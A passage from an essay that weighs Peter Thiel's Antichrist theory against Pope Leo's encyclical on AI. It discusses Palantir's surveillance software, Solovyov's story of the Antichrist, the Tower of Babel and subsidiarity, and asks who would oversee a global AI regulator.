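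The resemblance doesn't prove that Thiel is insincere, and Lichtenberg himself calls him a serious intellectual. A fairer test is whether the theory ever counts against something Thiel profits from. It should count against Palantir, which sells states software that combines large amounts of data about people, because a world government could hardly control everyone without such software. The columnist Ross Douthat raised roughly this point when he asked Thiel whether Palantir's technology could be a tool for the Antichrist. Thiel's insistence that the Antichrist hates science doesn't answer it, because a ruler could ban new inventions and keep using the old surveillance systems. After Nashville, Smiley's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (2026) proposed Thiel himself as a candidate, citing his wealth, his influence and his technology for helping the state watch its citizens. This is no better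 as theology than Thiel's case against Küng, but it shows how easily writers can fit the description to someone they already distrust.

Lichtenberg also objects that the theory closes off debate. People can discuss whether a testing law is well drafted, and perhaps improve it, but they can't compromise with the Antichrist. Thiel's own sources allow finer distinctions. In Solovyov's story, the Antichrist offers each of the divided churches what it has always wanted, and most of their members accept. An elderly monk then asks him what he believes about Christ, and he can't answer. The Christians who resist him object to him and to what he wants in return for peace and prosperity, not to peace and prosperity themselves.

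### Babel and local decisions

Leo has his own biblical picture of power gathered in too few hands, the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, the builders all speak one language and want to make a name for themselves, and God stops them by confusing their speech and scattering them. The story also suits Thiel's argument against a single world order well. Leo prefers the model of the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls in the Book of Nehemiah, a more local effort in which many people repair the stretch in front of their own houses.

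The encyclical is a poor example of what Thiel fears. Leo objects to monopoly control of AI and warns against letting the state absorb individuals and families. He also favors local decisions, under the principle of subsidiarity, which would count against a world agency that tried to decide how every school and hospital used AI.

Subsidiarity doesn't settle the matter in Leo's favour, because it can also justify global rules. Somebody would have to decide which problems need a global solution, and a global body would have an interest in deciding that many do. In the encyclical, Leo calls for independent oversight of AI, but he doesn't explain who would oversee an international regulator or how a country could overrule it.
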